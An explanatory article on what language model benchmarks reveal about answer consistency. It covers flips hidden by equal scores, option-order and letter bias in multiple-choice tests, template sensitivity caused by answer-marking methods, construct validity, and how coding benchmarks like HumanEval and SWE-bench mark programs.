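# What language model benchmarks show about consistency and phrasing invariance

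## What a benchmark score says, and what consistency would require

A benchmark for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. The result is usually a single percentage, based in most cases on asking each question once, in one wording and one layout. That percentage is a poor guide to whether the model would give the same answers if the questions were put slightly differently.

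### From items to one number

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item, and the text of its question is its wording. A template surrounds the wording and stays the same from item to item. It contains the instructions, the labels on the options, and the form the answer should take. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a typical template in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. It began with an instruction to reply with only an option number from 1 to 4, then gave the question and the numbered options, and ended with a second request for only a number. They counted the option number the model gave the highest probability as its answer and compared it with the answer key (the recorded correct answers). They then computed the aggregate accuracy, which is the share of items the model got right.

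Interpreting a benchmark score also requires deciding what it represents. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to capture from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer.

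Changing the template alone can change a benchmark score substantially. *PROOF* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, kept the fact, the options and the correct answer fixed and varied only the wording of the request, in ways meant to be neutral. A concise instruction lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score by 26.53 points and raised Granite 3.3 8B's by 14.77. These are the extremes of a large table, so the usual shift is smaller. Lunardi and colleagues noticed no change in answers when they altered their own template, but they did not test this systematically, so the *PROOF* results deserve more weight.

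Benchmarks fall into three families by how they mark an answer. In a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law, the model picks one of several options, and software compares the pick with the answer key.

In a coding benchmark such as HumanEval, the model writes a program to fit a description, and software runs that program against a set of tests. The item counts as solved if the program passes every test, whatever the code looks like.

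In a judge-scored conversation benchmark such as MT-Bench, the model writes open-ended replies, and a second language model, the judge, grades each reply or picks the better of two. The score is the average grade or the share of comparisons won, so it depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

A rewording changes an item's wording but keeps its meaning and correct answer. A model has phrasing invariance on an item if it gives the same answer under all the item's rewordings. It has positional robustness if it gives the same answer regardless of where the options, documents or compared responses appear. Models used as judges can fail these tests too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent sets of judging instructions changed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases, though this is a small sample.

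Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers to exactly the same input. Much of it arises because models usually choose their next word partly at random. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked whether one village lies south of another, was right in 8 runs out of 10, but in only 3 out of 10 when the two names were swapped. Swapping the names reverses the correct answer, so the second question is a new item rather than a rewording, but a model that knew where the villages were would have answered both correctly. A benchmark that asked either question once would have recorded only a right or wrong answer, not how often the model got it right.

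A model's decisions can vary somewhat even without deliberate randomness. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how far one can shrink a model before its decisions change, therefore also reruns the original model with different batch sizes and row orders and counts the decisions that change. That count is a noise floor, the inconsistency we would measure even if the change under study had no effect.

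None of these properties implies that the answers are right. A program that replies "1" to every multiple-choice question has perfect phrasing invariance and no run-to-run variation, but it scores about 25% on four-option items. It does fail on positional robustness, because "1" refers to a different answer once the options move. Some real models may well behave this way. Four of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested have the same accuracy as one another, to two decimals, on each of six benchmarks. These accuracies are all between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if each model kept returning the same number.

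Their wider results show the same pattern. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models the correlation was +0.79. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on clinical questions, calls the combination of high consistency and low accuracy "reliable incorrectness". The danger is that a doctor who gets the same wrong diagnosis five times may start to believe it.

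### Two scores of 80

If a model gets 80 of 100 items right under wording A and 80 right under wording B, the two scores don't show how many items changed result. It could be as few as 0 or as many as 40.

A flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If *b* items were right under A and wrong under B, then exactly *b* items must have been wrong under A and right under B, because the total under B is still 80.

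| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 80 − *b* | *b* | 80 |
| Wrong under A | *b* | 20 − *b* | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Only 20 items were wrong under A, so *b* can be anything from 0 to 20, and the number of flips, 2*b*, can be any even number from 0 to 40. If *b* is 0, the model got the same 80 items right both times. If *b* is 20, it got 20 of those 80 wrong the second time and got all 20 of the items it had missed right. The scores are the same in both cases, but the worst-case accuracy, the share of items right under every wording tried, is 80% in the first and 60% in the second.

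The same reasoning works for any two scores. If the model gets *m* out of *N* items right with one wording and *n* with another, the number of flips is at least the difference between *m* and *n*, and at most the smaller of *m* + *n* and 2*N* − *m* − *n*. Two scores of 95 out of 100 allow at most 10 flips, while two scores of 50 allow all 100 items to flip. High scores therefore limit inconsistency, but only across the wordings tested.

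Finding the exact number of flips, rather than a range, requires the results for each item, or at least one cell of the table. If the two totals are known, the number of items answered correctly both times determines the number of flips, and vice versa. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to connect two measures from separate research groups. Flips measure item-level consistency, which is whether each item gets the same result across conditions.

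A model can also change its answer without flipping, by moving from one wrong option to another, so in the example up to 20 answers could change even with zero flips. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use "flips" for changes between right and wrong, which they found in compressed models whose accuracy had barely changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* uses the same word for any change in the model's top option, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

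*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on validated rewordings of questions, with randomness in the models' word choice switched off. On a sample from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the original wordings and 79.2% again when the most frequent result across all wordings decided each item. Yet the two results disagreed on 9.72% of the questions, well inside the range of 0% to 41.6% that is possible with two scores of 79.2%. Two single wordings could easily disagree more, because a majority vote smooths out the oddities of any one wording.

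Across the study's four benchmarks, accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points while disagreement reached 23%. Among the cases with no change in accuracy, the highest disagreement was 23.12%, for a small Qwen 3 model on TruthfulQA. Answers there were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the disagreement may be between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent. The models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, so its percentages are a poor forecast for a current system, but it is still possible for a model's accuracy to stay the same while its individual answers change.

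Specialised models can also change many of their answers under rewording while their overall accuracy stays almost the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions changed the answers to 8–23% of items, with no detectable change in accuracy. In *SecJev* (2026), which tests small models on computer-security decisions, rewording lowered one model's accuracy from 95% to 89% on one task and raised it from 88% to 95% on another. Its total number of correct answers over 1,400 pairs of questions changed by only one. On a third task, only 77% of its answers stayed the same, though its accuracy changed by just one percentage point.

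### What it takes for a test to measure consistency

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, and each has a clear counterpart in tests of consistency.

A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the property it is meant to measure. A benchmark that uses each item only once lacks face validity as a test of consistency, because there is no second answer to compare with the first. A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of the property. A test that rewords questions but never reorders the answer options or repeats a run covers one part of consistency, and its makers shouldn't report the result as "consistency" without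 saying which part they tested.

Convergent validity requires that tests of the same property agree. If two teams write their own rewordings for the same subject matter, the models that look steady on one set should look steady on the other. Discriminant validity requires that a test not simply measure some other property, and for consistency the obvious candidate is accuracy. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the order of options, the share of items whose answer changed fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), so that share adds little information beyond accuracy. The two can still differ on single items, since a model that keeps the same wrong answer is consistent but inaccurate.

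Criterion validity is how well a test score agrees with some outcome outside the test. For a hospital, the relevant outcome is whether two clinicians who describe the same case in their own words will get the same answer from a model. A consistency score is useful there if it predicts that outcome, and a score based on machine-written rewordings of exam questions might not predict it.

Few benchmark makers go through these questions. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, which the team checked against human labels on 50 papers, left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the phenomenon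 it meant to measure, chose its items, scored the answers and justified its claims.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts. In 12.3%, all the items came from data that was easy to get. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined space of tasks, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid. These figures are approximate. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded independently, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

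Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, from defining the phenomenon to justifying the claim of validity, and one bears directly on consistency. Exams for people rarely ask the same question in several phrasings because there is little point. But language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, so Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations among the items. They say rewording questions would have improved GSM8K, a benchmark they otherwise rate as generally valid.

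### Putting a number on validity

One of the review's authors has tried to turn convergent and discriminant validity into something one can calculate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use for survey answers:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of underlying capabilities, L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e is the error term, the part of the scores that the capabilities don't explain. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, both should load on the same capability (convergent validity), and a geography quiz should load on it less (discriminant validity). Quirks of wording and format belong in e. Principal component analysis, an alternative method,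 has no error term, so these quirks are mixed into its estimates of capability.

Kearns fitted several versions of a factor model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The plain version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and largely followed model size. His own version lets model size influence the capabilities and relates capability to score with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The S-shaped curve seems to explain much of the change, since a version with the curve but without model size split the variance almost identically. His version also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average error than the rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically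 significant.

The proposal has a more basic limit for measuring consistency, because it uses only one average score per model per task group, under one template. The error term absorbs wording effects along with every other peculiarity of the task, and the data can't separate them. The method can't distinguish two models with equal averages, even if rewording would change one model's results on 40 items and the other's on none. Measuring consistency would first require running the same items under several wordings.

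The results a benchmark reports determine what it can show about consistency. An 80% score from one wording supports a claim only about that wording. A score from a second wording puts bounds on how many items changed result, and item-by-item results give the exact number. How much that number means depends on what counts as a changed result, since a different option letter, a failed software test and a judge's change of preference are quite different events.

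## Reading a multiple-choice score

The recorded answer to a multiple-choice question changes either because the model chose a different option or because the marking software misread a reply that made the same choice in different words. To judge whether a score supports a claim of consistency, a reader therefore needs to know how the software extracts answers from replies and which features of the question stayed the same throughout the test.

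### What MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA ask

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure the knowledge models acquire in training. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and its options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

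By mid-2024 the leading models were all scoring 86–87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. They then added science and engineering problems from other collections, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, which took most questions from four options to ten. Experts checked the new options, because some that were meant to be wrong were actually right. Of the 12,032 questions in the final set, 83% have ten options and the rest have fewer, so random guessing scores a little over 10%.

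GPQA is harder still. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour online, while experts in the relevant field got 65%. Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question in that subset is worth about half a percentage point.

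### How software reads off an answer

In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of multiple choice to how easily software can extract an answer and match it to the key. But there are at least four ways to do this, and they can give different results.

The original MMLU method takes a model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the four option letters, not from text it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Hendrycks and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:" and record whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of coming next. This always yields an answer, even from a model that is poor at following instructions. However, if the most probable next token is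 "The", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and the most probable letter may not match the option the model would have named in a written reply.

A tester can instead let the model write its reply and compare the letter it gives with the answer key. This is closer to what a user sees, but a strict comparison marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds other words.

Pattern extraction allows for longer replies. The MMLU-Pro software searches the model's reasoning for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it looks for "answer:" and a letter, and if that also fails, it picks one of the options at random. A random pick is right about one time in ten and may change between runs, so the marking software can cause some of the variation in a model's score. The effect is small for a capable model. When Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors,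 they attributed 5% to the model making no selection and 1% to failed extraction.

The most flexible method gives a judge the question, the answer recorded as correct and the model's reply, and asks whether the two answers match. The judge doesn't need to solve the problem, so its task is much easier than grading an open conversation.

Suppose the correct answer is C and the model writes "I have chosen option C". A judge would mark this right, but a strict comparison with the single letter C would mark it wrong. Neither MMLU-Pro pattern would match, so the MMLU-Pro software would pick an option at random. The option-probability method wouldn't use the sentence at all. It would compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the model was about to write "I".

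These differences affect what researchers conclude about consistency. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier studies of option order used only the probability of the first token, and it compares that method with reading the answers models write out. It concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) are "more robust multiple choice selectors than you think".

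### What the format holds fixed

A standard run uses one wording of each question, one template, one set of option labels and one order of options. A user who asked the same thing might change any of these.

Benchmark makers usually spread the correct answers about evenly over the positions, which stops a model that always picks A from getting a high score. But this also makes the habit hard to see in the total score, because the model gains on the questions where A is correct and loses on the rest.

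Adding answer options may make a model's total score less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that scores typically varied by 4–5 percentage points on MMLU, and by up to 10.98. On MMLU-Pro, which has more options per question, scores typically varied by about 2 points, and by up to 3.74. The two benchmarks also have different questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra options.

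The options also help the model, and people asking real questions rarely supply them. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) asked three models 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, once with options and once requesting a one-sentence answer. All three scored higher with the options. For GPT-4, the correlation between results in the two formats was only 0.39, so it often got a question right in one format and wrong in the other. Consistent choices among four options are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer consistently without them.

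### Favouring a slot or favouring a letter

A model with position bias tends to pick the option in a particular slot, such as the first, while one with token bias tends to pick a particular label, such as A, wherever it appears. In an ordinary question, A is always the label on the first option, so the two biases look the same. To tell them apart, a tester must move the letters and the options independently.

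Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, asked each question twice, with one change in between. They ran three versions of this test:

- They reversed the letters but left the options in place, so the labels ran D, C, B, A.
- They reversed the options and let each keep its letter.
- They reversed the options under letters that still ran from A to D, which is the usual way to reorder a question.

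Two imaginary models show how this works. One always picks the first slot, and the other always picks the letter A.

| Change between the two runs | Always picks the first slot | Always picks the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| Letters reversed, options in place | Same answer | Different answer |
| Options reversed, each keeping its letter | Different answer | Same answer |
| Options reversed under fixed letters | Different answer | Different answer |

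Some real models came close to these extremes. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters followed the slot, changing its result on 4% of questions when only the letters moved and on 97% when the options moved with their letters. The 13-billion version followed the letter, changing its result on 89% of questions when only the letters moved and on 4% when the options moved with their letters. Both models scored 44–47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

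Stronger models were biased by both the letters and the order of the options. On MMLU, Google's PaLM 2 changed its result on 16% of questions when only the letters moved, 26% when the options moved with their letters, and 32% when the options moved under fixed letters. The two biases can also offset each other. GPT-3.5 changed 31% of its MMLU results when the options moved with their letters, but 29% when they moved under fixed letters. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, and order mattered more than letters in 17 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. Some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, which repeating the unchanged questions would help to measure.

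*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) concluded instead that token bias is the main cause and position bias is less regular. It studied the probabilities models assign to the option letters, while Wei and colleagues mostly had only the written answers, so the marking method may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of model also matters, since two sizes of LLaMA 2 behaved in opposite ways on the same questions.

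Both papers propose corrections. The 2023 paper's method, PriDe, estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of content, then separates that bias from the model's prediction. Wei and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on each question with the options in two orders, multiplied the two probabilities each option received, and chose the option with the largest product. This raised accuracy on MMLU by 2.2 to 2.6 points. Corrections like these give a better estimate of how well the model can choose an answer by its content, but a user who asks once in one order still gets the uncorrected answer.

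### Option order in 2023 and 2024

The largest early figures for sensitivity to the order of options came from a deliberately severe test. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on questions from five sets. They used the correct answers to find the most and least favourable orders for each question. On the abstract algebra part of MMLU, GPT-4 scored 57% with the original order, 27% with the worst orders and 80% with the best. Across the two models and five sets, the gap between best and worst ranged from about 13 to 75 points.

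The 27% is a worst-case accuracy. The 53-point difference between 27% and 80% is the share of questions that GPT-4 got right in some orders and wrong in others. This difference measures consistency on individual questions, but trying more orders can only widen it. A model that guessed at random among three options would show a difference of about 91 points over the six possible orders, so a large difference may reflect ignorance as well as a preference for certain answer positions.

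Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three plausible options and a preference for certain positions then settles the choice. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This would be stronger evidence if it were reported alongside the rate for questions whose answers didn't change with order. Wei and colleagues similarly found that the more capable models' results changed more often on harder subjects.

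Reordering the options can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. In the 2024 paper that compared multiple-choice and one-sentence answers, Li and colleagues always put the correct option last and swapped the first two options. On 300 simple mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with both orders. But among its wrong answers, the share that went to the third option rose from 18% to 36%, though that option hadn't moved. The share that went to the option that was originally first fell from 22% to 3%.

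Leaderboard rankings are also sensitive to the order of options. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes to benchmarks such as MMLU, including reordering the options and changing how the answer is selected, could move a model by up to 8 places. Changes in rank aren't surprising when scores are so close together. Wang and colleagues list four models that scored between 78% and 82% on MMLU, so the usual 4–5 point effect of a new prompt could easily reorder them.

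### Moving the correct answer in newer models

After the 2024 paper, a different team, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), tested eight more recent models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They placed the correct answer at A for every MMLU question, then at B, C and D in turn, and measured accuracy each time. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. A model that always answered A would have a gap of 100 points.

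There were four kinds of prompt. The model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought), and it did each both with no worked examples and with five. The table gives each model's gap in percentage points with its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning before the answer, switched off.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
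|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model had the largest gap, 56.9 points, when it answered directly after five examples. With no examples, its gap was 15.3. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V4 one of 8.1 under the same conditions. The examples may cause some of the gap, because their correct answers may not be evenly spread over the letters, and a model can pick up that pattern.

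Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model clearly has more than the rest, but the trend is hard to see among the others. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 3.8 points, slightly smaller than GPT-5.2's 4.4 and DeepSeek-V4's 4.6.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a weaker preference for certain positions either. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions wherever the correct option is, and guesses on the rest. If it guesses position *k* with probability *g*ₖ, its accuracy when the correct answer is at *k* is

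*a*ₖ = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*ₖ

and the gap between the best and worst positions is

gap = (1 − *s*)(*g*max − *g*min)

When a model guesses, it might pick A 60% of the time and D 10% of the time, with B and C in between. If it can answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing, its accuracy is 30 points higher when the correct answer is A than when it is D. If it can answer 90% without guessing, the gap is 5 points, though its guesses are just as biased. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into those they can answer and those they guess on, but this is a reason to expect smaller gaps from more accurate models even if their biases are unchanged. This reasoning also fits the strong link between accuracy and stability under reordering in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*.

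Chain of thought reduced the gap for six of the eight models when they were given no examples, and for seven when they were given five. GPT-5.2 was an exception both times. Its gap stayed at 3.6 with no examples and rose from 2.2 to 8.1 with five. So the effect is common, but we can't assume it for a particular model without testing that model.

The gaps were often larger in other languages. Li and colleagues tested 1,425 questions in each of Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, using chain of thought and no examples. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English. Qwen3-32B's gap was 29.5 in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 in all five languages. English results alone therefore don't show that a model is robust to answer position in other languages.

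Li and colleagues also describe models in thinking mode as "nearly immune" to position bias, but the evidence comes from only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier in thinking mode. Without thinking mode, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 1.5 points in English, so it had little room to improve, and its accuracy fell when thinking was on. These results are encouraging for DeepSeek-V3.2 but are weak evidence about thinking models in general.

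The design also can't separate position bias from token bias, because each letter stays in its usual slot while the correct answer moves. Another limit is that it compares the accuracies at each position, not the answers to individual questions. Suppose a model scores 90% with the correct answer in each of the four positions, so that its gap is zero. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in all four positions, would be 90% if it missed the same questions every time, but only 60% if it missed a different 10% at each position. The gap is good at detecting a preference that runs through the whole benchmark, such as a habit of choosing A, but it misses preferences that differ from question to question and cancel out in the total.

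### Moving a document instead of an option

Position can also matter when a model has to find an answer in a set of documents. In many applications, a search system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, last or at one of three points in between. They used 500 questions in each of four languages.

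Most models did better when the relevant document was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. This U-shaped pattern is known as "lost in the middle", and in earlier work it lowered GPT-3.5's score by more than 20 points. The gaps were smaller in the newer models. In English they ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the average over all models and languages was 4.1. In the multiple-choice test, by contrast, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first.

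Gaps of two or three points on 500 questions are hard to interpret. Suppose that between any two document positions, 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with both changes equally likely. No position would have a real advantage, but the best and worst of five accuracies would still differ by about 2.3 points on average. So GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap could come from a small position effect, or from changes like these with no position effect.

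Thinking mode again made the two DeepSeek models steadier. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. The ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of them and had left out the most relevant document in 27.7%. They found no clear reason for the remaining third.

### Is template sensitivity a marking error?

Many papers, including a 2023 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues on prompt formatting, have reported that scores and rankings depend heavily on the template. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. They tested 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 templates each. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared marking by option probability with marking by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was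 given the correct answer.

The most striking case is Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When its answers were scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored them, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

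Guessing would produce an accuracy of 25%. It is more likely that the scoring used the wrong tokens' probabilities than that a new template made the model lose so much knowledge of school science. One template asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most probable next token is "I" rather than a letter. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them. These features may not have caused the low scores, but they show how a method designed for one template can fail on another.

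Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, and averaged it over all pairs of templates. The table covers the four models for which they could use both marking methods. With four models, swapping two neighbouring models in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

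| Benchmark | Marked by option probability | Marked by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Better marking made the rankings steadier on all three benchmarks, but they still changed a good deal on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also give a judge-marked figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but it covers all seven models, including three commercial ones. On ARC-Challenge, those three scored well above the other four, which makes the overall ranking more stable even if the order within each group changes. The four-model figures are therefore fairer for comparing the two marking methods.

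Simple, carefully designed rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with written answers, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions. The average rank correlation was 0.96 with both the software and the judge. Whether a tester uses rules or a judge, the marking method needs to handle every form of answer the templates elicit.

The judge seems reliable on multiple-choice questions. Three students independently marked a sample of the answers, and their majority decisions agreed almost perfectly with the judge's on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave very similar results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The judge here only checks one reply against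 a known answer, so the position biases of judges that compare two replies should not apply.

The students' marks are also the best test of the paper's main claim. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues then counted the questions the model got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
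|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues consider these rates high and conclude that the template has minimal effect on correctness. But even with human marking, the result changed at least once on 27% of the questions, and on GPQA Diamond it changed on nearly half. Gemma-2's result changed on 14% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but the changes largely cancelled out, so its accuracy across the templates had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

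The 27% figure also overstates the risk for a user who switches from one template to another, because a question counts as changed if just one of the 12 templates gives a different result. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score for each benchmark, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score for GPQA Diamond was 0.67. Two right-or-wrong results can disagree by chance at most half the time, so a pair of templates disagreed on at most about 16% of the questions. If Gemma-2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge sample was close to its usual 90%, the equivalent figure there is about 4%. Each benchmark was tested with only 50 questions and one model. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the students disagreed with one another more often, so some of the changes there may be marking errors.

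Hua and colleagues are probably right that poor marking caused much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. But some of the remaining changes are real, and the standard deviation of the total score doesn't show how many. Their tests also provide little evidence about full phrasing invariance, because the 12 templates used on the multiple-choice benchmarks changed the instructions, the labels and the requested form of reply but not the wording of the question. A model could pass this test and still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

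## Reading a coding score

Coding benchmarks score a program by running tests on it, because two correct programs can have almost no text in common. A pass shows that one program, written from one description, gave the right results in the cases the tests cover. It doesn't show that the model would write a working program from a reworded description, or that two programs that both pass would behave alike in cases the tests don't cover.

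### How tests mark a program

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because models had already trained on much of the code on the web. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, which is a plain-English description of what the function should do. In one problem, the function should return a list with every number increased by 1. A test might supply the list 1, 2, 3 and check that the result is 2, 3, 4. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

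Chen and colleagues also compared the text of each program with a reference solution. Wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than correct ones, which is a good reason to run the code instead. MBPP, a set of 974 mostly easier Python problems written by online workers, also scores programs by running them against tests.

SWE-bench uses real software projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of edits to the code). As *UTBoost* (2025) explains, the patch must pass both the tests that failed before the developers' own fix and the tests that already passed. The model doesn't see these tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the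 developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that other files test.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after 93 professional developers checked the issues and tests. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks from larger projects.

### Tests that accept too much or too little

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, describe a wrong program that passed its original tests. The task was to return the distinct numbers in a list in sorted order. A model's Java program removed the duplicates but never sorted anything. It passed because the Java structure it used happens to return small positive numbers in ascending order. When the list contained −1 to −6, the program returned them in descending order, and a stricter set of tests caught the mistake.

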